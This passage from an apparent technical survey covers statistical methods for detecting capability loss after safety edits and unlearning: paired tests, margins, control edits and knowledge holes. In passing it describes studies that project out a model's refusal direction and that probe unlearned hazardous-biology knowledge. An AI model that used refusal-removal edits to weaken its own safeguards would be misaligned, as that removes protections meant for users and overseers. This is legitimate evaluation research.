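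Questions that the original and modified models both get right or both get wrong don't show whether the change helped or hurt, so Kübler and colleagues suggest removing questions whose answers are unlikely to flip between right and wrong. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten times on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with some randomness in its answers. It was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of the 12,032 questions. The remaining questions included 86% of the flips that 4-bit compression had caused. Removing questions this way is riskier for safety edits, because an edit that erases a whole subject can make the model fail questions the original always got right, and the shortened test would no longer contain them.

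McNemar's test works only when each answer is marked right or wrong. For graded answers, Kübler and colleagues swap the two models' scores on randomly chosen questions, recompute the difference and repeat this many times. The p-value is roughly the share of repeats in which the difference is at least as large as the real one. On written answers to TruthfulQA, this method gave p = 0.0014 for the loss after 8-bit compression, compared with 0.047 when they first converted each grade to right or wrong. If a model answers every question several times, the tester should first average the scores for each question, because ten answers to one question are not ten independent questions.

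### Flips without an edit

Some flips occur even when nobody has changed the model. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on six benchmarks totaling 25,282 questions, then repeated the run four times. One repeat used the same command. The others used different software, one processor instead of eight, or an older type of processor. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the questions flipped, though accuracy did not fall significantly in any repeat.

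The flips come from rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes a token. In the repeat with the same command, 328 of the 331 flips were on MATH, which requires long written solutions that a single changed token can derail. The flip rate on MATH was 6.6%, while four of the other benchmarks had none.

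A developer should therefore rerun the unedited model before attributing flips to an edit. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed models, does this while varying the batch size and data order. Each benchmark needs its own baseline flip rate, because a 5% rate would be unremarkable on MATH but a clear sign of change on a multiple-choice test.

Changing the test procedure can shift a model's score far more than rerunning the same test. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, found that three ways of wording the MMLU prompt gave scores 2 to 10 points apart, while the largest change they saw from 4-bit compression was 3.2 points. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), one model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% when only the rule for extracting the final answer from its text changed. A fair comparison of the original and edited models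 therefore needs the same prompt and extraction rule for both.

### Combining benchmarks

A suite of tests gives the tester several sets of flips. Testing each benchmark separately at the 5% level invites false alarms. If an edit did nothing, separate tests of the 57 MMLU subjects would still flag about three of them on average. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to get one p-value for the whole suite:

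- The pooled test adds up all the losses and all the gains and applies McNemar's test once. Every question has equal weight, so large benchmarks dominate. This works best when an edit weakens many abilities slightly.
- The max drop test measures each benchmark's excess of losses in standard errors and keeps the largest. A simulation then replaces every flip with a coin toss, to show how large the worst result would be by chance. This is the most sensitive method when only one benchmark suffers.
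- Fisher's method computes a p-value for each benchmark and adds their logarithms, −2 Σ ln pᵢ. With T benchmarks, the tester compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with 2T degrees of freedom. In simulations its sensitivity fell between those of the other two.

The choice of test can matter a lot. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 8-bit weights had 577 losses and 549 gains across the suite, and the pooled test gave p = 0.21. But on GPQA it had 17 losses and only 4 gains. The max drop test gave p = 0.014, and Fisher's method gave p = 0.013.

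Collateral damage from a safety edit is often local, like the virology loss in Zephyr-7B, so the max drop test is probably the most useful of the three tests. Its result depends on how the tester divides the material, so the tester should enter each MMLU subject separately.

With enough questions, even tiny drops in accuracy become detectable. Kübler and colleagues stored some of the intermediate results of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in 8 bits and tested it on 20,282 questions. The change turned 453 right answers wrong and 395 wrong answers right, lowering accuracy by 0.29 percentage points. The pooled test gave p = 0.025, but Fisher's method gave 0.076, so the evidence is moderate. They flag a model when any of three p-values is below 0.05, which could in theory raise the false-alarm rate to 15%, though the rate was lower in simulations.

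### The dispute over counting flips

Kübler and colleagues' method competes with an earlier proposal by Dutta and colleagues to measure damage by the number of flips itself. In their 2024 experiments, six compression schemes changed accuracy by at most about 2 points but flipped up to 13.6% of answers. Gains and losses roughly cancelled because models tend to be less confident when wrong, which makes wrong answers easier to change. In the chat version of Llama2-70b, 4-bit compression changed 13.2% of the wrong MMLU answers and 5.0% of the right ones. With four options, a wrong answer that changes has at least a one-in-three chance of becoming right.

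Kübler and colleagues object that answer flips also occur in harmless reruns and don't show whether a model got worse. Of two 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one flipped 8.7% of answers and was 0.04 points more accurate than the original, while the other flipped 9.0% and was 0.79 points less accurate (pooled p of about 0.00002). They also reject treating changes of up to 2 points as negligible, since a large test can show that a much smaller drop is real.

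A flip count can't establish a loss of accuracy. But an edit that removed some chemistry knowledge and happened to improve some history knowledge would pass McNemar's test, even though both changes lie outside its target. Singh found an extreme case among published results for compressed models. On an MMLU subject with 198 questions, one model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others. Its score matched the original model's and p was 1.0, although about a third of its results had changed. Of 1,707 such comparisons, 145 had identical scores, and 128 of those contained flips.

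Kübler and colleagues also argue that there is no principled null hypothesis for flips, so a developer can't say how many to expect from a harmless change. Rerunning the unedited model provides a partial baseline by showing how many flips occur when the weights stay the same. A developer can report the edited model's flip rate next to that baseline and use McNemar's test to check whether flips in one direction significantly outnumber those in the other.

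### No significant drop and no serious harm

A small test can easily miss serious damage. Developers often treat the lack of a significant drop as evidence that an edit was harmless, which means that a harmful edit is more likely to pass when the test is weak. To support a claim of harmlessness, the developer has to set a margin, the largest acceptable loss, and then show that the true loss is probably smaller. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Medical regulators require the margin to be set in advance in such trials, according to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026).

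In the worked example, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the loss is 2.0 + 1.645 × 1.0, or about 3.6 points. A promise of "less than 2 points lost" is therefore unsupported, while a promise of "less than 4 points" would hold if the developer had chosen that margin beforehand. The same calculation gives very different bounds for tests of other sizes:

| Test | Losses / gains | Drop (points) | p for a drop | Upper bound on the loss (points) |
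|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 questions | 6 / 4 | 2.0 | 0.38 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 questions (worked example) | 60 / 40 | 2.0 | 0.028 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 questions | 600 / 400 | 2.0 | below 0.0001 | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct (Kübler and colleagues) | 453 / 395 | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.5 |

The 100-question test shows no statistically significant drop, but the true loss could still be 7 points. The 70-billion-parameter model has a statistically significant drop, but the loss is almost certainly below 1 point. A developer who can tolerate a loss of up to 1 point should accept the second result and not the first.

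As *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends, the margin should come from a practical requirement or a known level of noise, not from a round number. A wide margin makes a claim of equivalence easy to support but nearly worthless. In *NOLLI* (2026), which compares English and Korean versions of the same puzzles, gaps of up to 4.8 points count as equivalent because the margin is 10. Another option, used in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), is to report the tightest margin the data support, so that readers can judge whether it is acceptable. In the worked example, that margin would be 3.6 points.

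Published claims rarely meet this standard. Singh examined 16 claims by researchers and companies that a compressed model was as good as its original. None stated a margin in advance, and none came with question-by-question results for the relevant tests, so readers couldn't run the paired test themselves.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied a margin to activation steering, which changes a model's activations at run time rather than its weights. Raj accepted a setting only if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stayed within the margin on each of three benchmarks, then tested the accepted settings on new questions. With a 1-point margin, 37.5% of the accepted settings kept both their intended effect and their accuracy, compared with 72.7% with a 3-point margin. A tuned weight edit needs the same test on new questions.

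### How many questions a test needs

Singh gives a formula for the number of questions needed to support a margin m when the flip rate is f:

N = (1.645 + 0.842)² f / m²

The constants correspond to a 5% error rate and 80% power. At the 10% flip rate of the worked example, a 2-point margin needs 1,546 questions. Halving the margin quadruples that number. The formula also assumes that the true loss is zero. If it is 1 point, only 1 point of the 2-point margin remains, and the test needs about 6,200 questions.

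Singh presents the formula for equivalence, meaning that a score has neither fallen nor risen by more than the margin. The power for that two-sided claim is only about 60%, because the result has to stay within a limit on each side. The 80% figure applies to the one-sided claim that the score has not fallen by more than the margin, which is usually all a safety edit requires.

Using the typical flip rates in the published comparisons, Singh calculated how many questions a 2-point margin requires on common benchmarks:

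| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Questions needed | Questions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | 14,042 |
| WinoGrande | 9.2% | 1,416 | 1,267 |
| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | 1,319 |
| IFEval | 5.2% | 800 | 541 |
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | 198 in the Diamond set |

IFEval and GPQA Diamond are too small to rule out a drop of 2 points or more, even at a typical flip rate. These flip rates were measured on compressed models, and a safety edit may flip more or fewer answers, so a developer should measure the rate on the edited model. In 71% of Singh's comparisons, the test could neither detect a drop nor rule out one of 2 points or more.

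Zhuang and colleagues calculated that, at a 10% flip rate, the smallest change a two-sided test can reliably detect is 8.9 points with 100 questions and 4.0 points with 500. Every change they observed after compression was smaller than 4 points. They hadn't saved the individual answers, so they couldn't measure the flip rate or run a paired test afterwards.

All these formulas treat the questions as independent, but questions on the same subject often aren't. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten. With 12,032 questions, four of the nine gaps were too small to resolve with 80% power, and that number rose to six after accounting for correlation within the 14 subjects. If m is the average number of questions per subject and ρ is the correlation between differences within a subject, the test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ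 times as many questions. For one pair, ρ was only 0.036, but with about 859 questions per subject, this raised the requirement from 432 questions to 13,621.

Safety edits are likely to produce this kind of clustering because they target particular subjects. If most of the 60 losses in the worked example were in two subjects, the p-value of 0.028 would overstate the evidence for a general decline. A breakdown of losses by subject would be more informative than the total.

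### Control edits

McNemar's test can show that an edit lowered a score, but not why. The loss might come from removing the targeted behaviour, or any change of that size might have caused it. Researchers can separate these possibilities with a control edit, which uses the same procedure but has no safety purpose, such as projecting out a random direction.

Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, made this comparison while studying how models describe their own replies. They edited six models to remove either the direction behind refusals or a random one, and gave each version 1,000 MMLU questions. The last two columns give the change in points from the original score:

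| Model | Original score (%) | Change without refusal direction | Change without random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.7 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 69.4 | +0.7 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.8 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 71.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.4 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.7 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

The random edits changed scores by between −0.6 and +0.5 points, and the refusal edits changed them by about as much in five of the six models. In the sixth, Qwen3-32B, the score fell 2.1 points after the refusal edit and rose 0.1 after the random one. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that both edits preserved general capability, but the scores don't establish that for this model. They don't report how many answers flipped. If 10% did, as in the worked example, p would be about 0.02 and the upper bound on the loss about 3.7 points. But this is the worst of six results,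 and six harmless edits would produce at least one p-value that low about 13% of the time. A paired test between the two edited versions of Qwen3-32B, on more questions, would give a clearer answer.

The random edits weren't entirely harmless. Nguyen and colleagues also compared how often a model said it had meant a reply it wrote itself with how often it said so when someone else had written the opening words. In Qwen3-14B, the difference was 41.8 points before editing and averaged −3.1 across ten edits that each removed one random direction, though the MMLU score had moved by only 0.6. The difference also shrank in three of the other four models for which they report this control. Without the control, they might have attributed the whole change to the refusal direction.

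### Matching the control to the edit

Random directions are easy to generate, and many studies use one as a control. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, chose a random direction because it is nearly perpendicular to the learned one. But being perpendicular doesn't make the two edits comparable in size. The disturbance from a projection depends on how much the activations vary along the removed direction, and they vary little along most random directions. In *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025), learned directions accounted for 1.63% to 4.82% of the variance in a model's representations, while random ones averaged between 0.049% and 0.259%. Removing a learned direction therefore removed at least six times as much variance. If it also does more damage, the larger size of the edit may be the whole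 explanation.

Matching the length of the change isn't enough either. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) added vectors of equal length to the residual stream of the smallest GPT-2 model and used KL divergence to measure how much its predictions changed. Ordinary random directions had less effect than directions drawn to match the covariance of real activations, which lie mostly where the activations vary most. The difference between two real activations had almost the same effect as the covariance-matched directions and is simpler to compute. For a projection, a developer could draw several such directions and keep those that remove about as much from activations on ordinary text as the safety edit does. For an ablation, the developer could ablate random neurons whose average activity is similar to that of the neurons in the safety edit.

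Raj used two further controls for steering. The first learns a direction from the same examples after shuffling their labels, which keeps the procedure but removes the concept. This wouldn't work for ProFS, because swapping the labels within a pair leaves its directions unchanged. A control for ProFS would need pairs that don't differ in toxicity. The second control has its strength adjusted until it shifts the model's output on unrelated prompts by the same KL divergence as the real intervention. This is a good way to check whether damage to a particular ability exceeds what a general disturbance of that size would cause. It can't show which edit disturbs the model more overall, because the developer has made the overall disturbance equal.

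One control edit is rarely enough, because random directions differ in their effects. By luck alone, a safety edit has a 1 in 21 chance, or just under 5%, of doing more damage than all of 20 matched controls. With 10 controls, the chance is 1 in 11.

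## Loss of knowledge close to the edited subject

Paired tests and control edits can show that a loss is real, but only for the questions on the test. The knowledge most at risk is usually close to the edited subject, and general exams have few questions about it. Researchers who edit single facts check this knowledge with a few fixed prompts per edit. Unlearning researchers have built larger tests, some of which search for failures automatically, and have found serious damage in models whose MMLU and MT-Bench scores had barely changed.

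### Locality, generalization and portability

Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome. Besides checking that the model now answers "Rome", researchers run three kinds of test near the edited fact:

| Test | What it checks | Example prompt | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The new fact holds in other wordings | To climb the Eiffel Tower, tourists should travel to | Rome |
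| Portability | The model draws the consequences of the new fact | The main language spoken around the Eiffel Tower is | Italian |
| Locality, or specificity | Other facts stay the same | The Louvre is in the city of | Paris |

Only locality measures collateral damage. The other two metrics measure whether the edit spread as far as it should. These aims can conflict, because an edit that spreads far enough to change the model's answer about the language may also change its answer about where the Louvre is.

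Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeSmith*, tested how far the effects of editing and unlearning spread in 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion parameters. They arranged facts in a hierarchy, from broad questions such as what the DNA double helix is down to details such as the year of its discovery. Editing often caused unintended changes to related facts, especially when the target was high in the hierarchy, while unlearning mostly failed to spread beyond its target. They tested only AlphaEdit for editing and ReLearn for unlearning, so the contrast may not hold for other methods. But safety edits usually target broad subjects, where editing caused the most unintended changes.

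The usual locality test is easy to pass. According to *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, a model passes a CounterFact locality prompt if it gives the true answer a higher probability than the edited one. Suppose the original model completes the Louvre prompt with "Paris" at 0.90 and "Rome" at 0.01, and an edit changes these probabilities to 0.03 and 0.02. The edited model still passes, although it will now almost always write something else. This helps explain how a collapsed model could get a perfect locality score.

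Each edit is also tested on only a short list of neighbouring facts, using plain prompts that never mention the edited subject. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a harder version, CounterFact+, which states the edit before the prompt. *Editing Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example "Windows 98 was a product of IBM. Windows Media Center, developed by", where the right answer is still Microsoft.

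Many edits fail when the edited subject appears in the context. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) tested this using ROME on GPT-J with 1,683 facts, and the model wrongly gave the edited answer in over half of the tests. MEMIT and PMET also failed often. In *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023), ROME scored high on generalization but poorly on the harder locality test. Some of these errors may not come from the edit, since even an unedited model may repeat a name such as "IBM" after reading it in the prompt, so testers need to give the original model the same prompts.

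Portability tests have a different gap. The best-known set, RippleEdits, consists of hand-labelled logical consequences of edits. For example, a model that learns that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also treat him as Lily-Rose Depp's sibling. Rinberg and colleagues point out that such a set covers only the edits somebody has labelled. It also misses spillover between subjects that are logically unrelated but often appear in the same texts.

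### Damage at different distances

Rinberg and colleagues generate test questions automatically for any target. They start from 584 topics in the WMDP biology questions, rank Wikipedia articles by similarity to each topic, and have a language model write five multiple-choice questions about each article. The ranking is rough, and the articles it places near "Agent Orange" include ones about a music album and the colour orange. But when one article was near a topic and the other far from it, paid volunteers judging which was closer agreed with the ranking 85% to 97% of the time.

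The researchers tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct, and all eight reduced accuracy most on topics near the target. With ELM, accuracy recovered smoothly as the topics became more distant, but with TAR and GradDiff it stayed well below the original at every distance. Earlier work on the same edited models had reported minimal losses on MMLU. For each method, accuracy also seemed to change with distance in nearly the same way on the other models they tried, so a developer may be able to learn something about a method's side effects from its results on another model.

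Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) also found in *What Should LLMs Forget* that performance deteriorated most on retained examples close to the removed material. Their unlearning method therefore trains on those examples more often.

Rinberg and colleagues' questions are all multiple choice, so they can miss damage to written answers.

### Searching for knowledge holes

Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, used written answers. They define a knowledge hole as a prompt that meets four conditions:

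1. The prompt is a valid, well-formed question.
2. The original model answers it well.
3. The unlearned model answers it badly.
4. The material that the developer wanted to remove does not contain the answer.

The fourth condition separates collateral damage from intended removal.

Ko and colleagues tested four methods: RMU, LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), Li and colleagues' successor to CUT, works in much the same way as CUT but pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. LLMU and GAKL use gradient ascent, with different ways of protecting other knowledge, and NPOGD treats harmful answers as examples of what the model should avoid. For RMU, Ko and colleagues used the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released after RMU training on biology papers. They trained the other three models themselves, starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct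 and using 50 harmful exchanges about subjects such as drugs and weapons.

The first set of prompts covers what Ko and colleagues call adjacent knowledge. A language model picked keywords from the removed material and wrote a harmless question about each. It used a text about a pipe bomb, for example, to produce questions about pipes in plumbing and potassium nitrate in farming. For RMU, five keywords from each of 200 text samples gave 1,000 questions.

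Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to produce the second set, training a separate model, Llama-2-7B, to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. Given a seed question, it wrote a new one, which the unlearned model answered. A judge model then gave a reward of 10 for a valid question with a gibberish answer, 0 for an invalid question, and intermediate rewards for other answers to valid questions, higher for worse answers. Bonuses for varied wording and topics kept the question writer from repeating one successful question. The researchers kept only the questions that the judge scored 10.

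GPT-4o mini then filtered out invalid questions and any that the removed material could help answer. This left 105 of the 1,000 keyword questions for RMU and 359 of the 1,627 searched questions. The researchers then removed near-duplicates and kept 75 of the searched questions. GPT-4o mini also graded the answers from 1 to 10, where a 1 usually meant the answer was incomplete or unintelligible.

| Method | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Adjacent questions: average score | Adjacent: lowest score after unlearning | Searched questions: average score | Searched: lowest score after unlearning |
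|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5 → 51.2 | 6.70 → 5.08 | 7.26 → 3.45 | 38.5% | 5.88 → 1.13 | 89.4% |
| GAKL | 53.5 → 51.6 | 6.70 → 5.49 | 7.26 → 2.26 | 75.2% | 6.10 → 1.13 | 89.4% |
| NPOGD | 53.5 → 53.6 | 6.70 → 6.04 | 7.26 → 3.66 | 31.7% | 6.22 → 1.19 | 82.3% |
| RMU | 58.5 → 57.4 | 7.26 → 6.96 | 7.85 → 4.50 | 45.7% | 7.75 → 1.04 | 98.7% |

RMU had little effect on general test scores, lowering MMLU by 1.1 points and MT-Bench by 0.3 and hardly changing ARC Easy and TruthfulQA. But the unlearned model got the lowest score on 48 of the 105 adjacent questions, a score the original model never received. When asked how virology relates to other sciences such as medicine and biochemistry, the unlearned model produced a string of disconnected words.

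### What the failure rates mean

Ko and colleagues trained the question writer to find failures and then discarded every question on which it hadn't succeeded. This selection would produce a failure rate near 100% even if failures were one in a million, so the 98.7% figure doesn't mean that RMU ruins nearly all answers, even within biology. The searched questions show that there are gaps in the model's knowledge and what they are like, but not how often users would come across them.

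The 45.7% figure is closer to a frequency, because the language model wrote the adjacent questions without feedback from the unlearned model. With 105 questions, the 95% margin of error is nearly 10 percentage points either way. The figure applies to questions built from keywords in biology papers, which someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails would rarely ask.

The filtering may also have made the damage look smaller. The removed biology papers contain a lot of harmless information, and the filter dropped any question that a paper might help answer. If one of the papers defines COVID-19, the filter drops the question "What is COVID-19?", even though few developers would want a model to forget the answer. The filter dropped nearly 90% of the keyword questions for RMU.

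Ko and colleagues' description of the searched questions as covering broad, unrelated topics fits LLMU, GAKL and NPOGD but not RMU. For the first three, the questions ranged over cooking, folklore and everyday advice. The GAKL model answered a question about telling whether a mushroom is edible by repeating "here". For RMU, the questions stayed mostly within virology, vaccines and related treatments. RMU's holes may therefore be concentrated near the target, although the search began partly from biology questions, which also made it more likely to find holes there.

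The damage to adjacent knowledge depends heavily on how long the unlearning runs. After 600 steps of LLMU training, the model still gave harmful answers to two of the 50 original prompts (4%), and its average score on adjacent questions was 7.01. By step 740 the harmful answers were gone, but the adjacent score had fallen to 3.45. Almost all of the adjacent damage happened while the training was removing the last two harmful answers. A developer who can accept a few remaining harmful answers might avoid much of the loss, though the search found holes even at step 400, when more than half of the answers were still harmful.

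The damage also varies between runs. Ko and colleagues repeated LLMU with three random seeds, training all the weights instead of a small added set, and had each model answer the questions three times. The adjacent score fell from 7.33 to 5.24 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.05. Two other judge models gave similar results, so the finding doesn't depend on one grader. The reported p-value of 0.016 matches a calculation that treats all nine sets of answers as independent. But the answers came from only three unlearned models, and three independent results with the same average and spread would give a p-value of about 0.22. The damage in one run may therefore poorly predict the damage in another, so a developer needs to test the exact model it will release.

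### Attempts to repair the holes

Ko and colleagues tried two repairs on LLMU, both of which trained the unlearned model on the questions it had failed. The first used ordinary gradient descent and raised the model's adjacent score from 3.45 to 7.49, about the level of the original model. But the model again gave harmful answers to 10% of the original prompts, and a new search found more failures, with 65.5% of the new questions getting the lowest score. The second repair trained the model to match the original's output probabilities on the failed questions. Only 15.0% of the newly found questions then got the lowest score, but the repair mostly undid the unlearning, as the model again answered 90% of the harmful prompts.

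The second repair was to start again from the original model, with the failed questions among the material to protect, and to repeat this for three rounds. No harmful answers came back, but the holes remained:

| Round | Adjacent questions: average score | Newly searched questions: average score | Newly searched: lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unlearning | 3.45 | 1.13 | 89.4% |
| 1 | 6.15 | 1.14 | 87.1% |
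| 2 | 2.45 | 1.06 | 94.9% |
| 3 | 4.66 | 1.09 | 91.7% |

Even the searched questions that the first round was meant to protect improved only from 1.11 to 2.25. The researchers kept the protected set at 817 examples, so each round's 700 failed questions replaced most of the general ones. A larger set might have worked better. The researchers suggest predicting which knowledge is at risk before unlearning, as Su and colleagues attempt with PreUnlearn.

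*Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent repair, SPAR, which did better on a narrower test. The test used models that take images as well as text, and gave them harmless tasks built around generic patterns from harmful answers, such as step-by-step instructions or "fill A with B". RMU lost more than 79% of the original model's answer quality on these tasks. SPAR keeps the unlearning from penalising the generic patterns and trains the model on harmful examples with the telling words masked out. It kept over 98% of the original quality, with no successful attacks on the harmful test prompts. But SPAR protects the same kind of pattern that the test measures, so a search like Ko and colleagues' would be a harder test.

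### Evidence from closed-form edits

All of these holes came from trained updates. RMU trains a model to scramble its activations when it meets hazardous text, so it may also scramble them on harmless text that resembles it. A projection removes a fixed component and isn't trained to scramble anything, which suggests that it would more often leave answers vague or wrong than unintelligible. But ROME, which is also a closed-form edit, has reduced models to nonsense, so fluent answers aren't guaranteed.

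The best comparison comes from Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*. They removed 18 concepts, such as Harry Potter and cannabis, from two models and then asked about similar subjects, such as other fantasy novels. One of their methods, SNMF, finds directions linked to the concept by factorizing the MLP activations and then projects them out of the MLP weights. The researchers ran RMU on the same concepts:

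| Model and edit | Similar subjects, multiple choice (%) | Similar subjects, written answers (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, unedited | 89.2 | 81.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SNMF projection | 69.9 | 48.2 | 48.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 72.4 | 46.0 | 50.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unedited | 92.4 | 79.3 | 65.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SNMF projection | 75.1 | 53.2 | 58.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RMU | 78.0 | 44.9 | 62.2 |

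The projection did about as much damage to similar subjects as RMU, and more to MMLU. Both methods harmed written answers more than multiple-choice ones. On multiple-choice questions, the projection made Llama lose 26% of its original advantage over guessing on similar subjects and 16% on MMLU. At least one closed-form edit therefore also concentrates damage near its target. These figures are favourable, because the researchers chose each method's settings partly for its accuracy on similar subjects.

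Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, found large differences among direct edits. When they used the fact editors MEMIT and AlphaEdit to erase whole concepts from Gemma-2-2B, the model kept only 38% and 40% of its original accuracy on similar subjects, compared with 77% after RMU. It kept 84% after their own method, PISCES, which uses a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks vectors into interpretable features) to find the concept's features in the MLP weights and reverse them. Knowing whether an edit is trained or computed directly therefore does little to help a developer predict how much nearby knowledge it will spare.

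Neither study searched for holes with reinforcement learning, but Suslik and colleagues came across something very similar. They combined SNMF with EMBER, which subtracts a concept's features from the vectors of a few tokens. After they used this combination to erase Valentine's Day from Llama, the model still described the scent of a rose normally. But it described a style of music when asked to define romance, and fell into a repetitive loop when asked for a romantic film. Incoherent answers were most common for words closely tied to the erased concept, and they also occurred with methods that don't change the token vectors. It is still unknown how common such holes are after a projection.

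### When a prompt mixes removed and retained material

A user's prompt can involve both dangerous and harmless subjects. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about whether Botox is a suitable treatment for migraine. Botox is a legitimate medicine, but its active ingredient, botulinum toxin, is also a potential weapon, so it is unclear whether the question belongs with the material to forget or to retain.

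One of BLUR's tests joins a question about removed material to an unrelated question and checks whether the model still answers the unrelated one. The score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's answer. After gradient ascent on the WMDP material, the score was 0.23 when the harmless question stood alone and 0.06 when it followed a hazardous one. Not all of that drop is damage, because the original model's answer can also change when the questions are joined. In one printed example, it explains Euler's theorem differently in the two cases, but the researchers don't report how large this effect is overall. The example also shows damage. One unlearned model gave a recognisable explanation of the theorem, with stray symbols in it, when asked about it alone, but no part of that explanation when a question about norovirus came first.

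BLUR's other test, which is easier to interpret, replaces wrong options in ordinary MMLU questions with terms from the removed material. In one example, a wrong answer to an algebra problem becomes "Mpro", the name of a viral protein. The right answer stays the same, and finding it requires no knowledge of virology. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while gradient ascent and two other methods changed by less than a point. RMU had the highest accuracy of these methods on the standard questions, so a tester who used only those would have missed how easily the inserted terms disrupt it.

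*RA$^2$* (2026) describes a more controlled version of this test, in which the model answers the same harmless question twice with only one cue changed, from a harmless term to one near the removed subject. Any consistent difference between the answers then comes from the cue.

### Where to set the boundary

When the removed and retained knowledge depend on each other, developers disagree about what a good edit should do. On the strict view, a thorough edit must also remove the harmless knowledge that the dangerous knowledge builds on. Rinberg and colleagues' results give this view some support. Accuracy fell much less on questions close to the WMDP items than on the items themselves, so a model can score near chance on WMDP and still know a good deal about the surrounding subject. A developer who holds the strict view would see a small loss in basic virology as a sign that the removal was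 shallow.

*RA$^2$* takes the lenient view that a harmless request doesn't become harmful by mentioning a dangerous subject, and that the model should still answer it. Xu and colleagues define the target even more narrowly. They argue that an edit to remove the title of Stephen King's first published novel should break the link between the question and the word "Carrie" and leave the rest of the sentence alone. This works for isolated facts but is harder to apply to a capability such as growing a virus, which draws on many individually harmless facts.

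Under both views, it is collateral damage if a model fails an algebra problem because one option names a protein, or loses its knowledge of plumbing. Such questions share words with the removed material but don't depend on it. The views disagree about questions whose answers would help someone reconstruct what the developer removed. A tester can label these questions before the edit and score them separately from the rest, so that readers who hold either view can use the results. Rinberg and colleagues similarly decline to say what the right curve is, because a loss that is excessive for one use may be acceptable for another.

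Evaluators also have to decide what counts as a good answer to the disputed questions. Hu, Kale and colleagues note that a model that had never seen the material might make something up, while a stock reply such as "I don't know" could reveal what the developer had removed. An unintelligible reply is no safer than a plain refusal, and a user can't tell from it whether the subject is off limits or the model is broken. Giving invented, stock and unintelligible replies the same low mark would hide differences that matter to the developer and the user.

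## Changes in behaviour that capability scores do not record

A benchmark scores each answer on criteria chosen in advance. If an edited model still solves a maths problem but adds an advertisement at the end, its GSM8K score stays the same. A tester who expected advertisements could easily count them, but to find changes they didn't expect, the tester has to compare the original and edited models' answers and then work out how they differ.

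### A pipeline for comparing answers

Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, automated this comparison. The main danger is false patterns. Given two piles of text, a language model can nearly always describe some difference between them, even if the difference is an accident of those samples. The pipeline therefore checks every description on new answers:

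1. Group the prompts by subject, so that each comparison covers one kind of situation.
2. Have the original and edited models answer the same prompts freely, with the same sampling settings and up to 112 tokens per answer.
3. Show 20 answers from each model to GPT-5, which describes in at most 100 words how the content differs. This description is the hypothesis for that group.
4. Test the hypothesis on answers to other prompts in the group. A judge model, Qwen3-Next-80B, reads the hypothesis and one answer without knowing which model wrote it. It then rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
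5. Keep the hypotheses that let the judge tell the models apart better than chance, after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures the judge's success. It is the probability that the judge rates a random answer from the original model higher than a random answer from the edited one. An AUC of 0.5 means the judge does no better than guessing, and 1 means it always tells the two apart.

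Pope and colleagues correct the p-values with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which keeps the expected share of false findings among those that pass at or below 5%. It sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that satisfies pᵢ ≤ 0.05 × i/M, and accepts that hypothesis and all those before it. If 41 of 135 hypotheses pass, the cutoff is 0.05 × 41/135, or about 0.015. A cutoff of 0.05/135, or about 0.0004, for every p-value would be much stricter.

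At the end, GPT-5 summarises the surviving hypotheses as a list of themes. The calls to GPT-5 and the judge cost about 9 cents per hypothesis.

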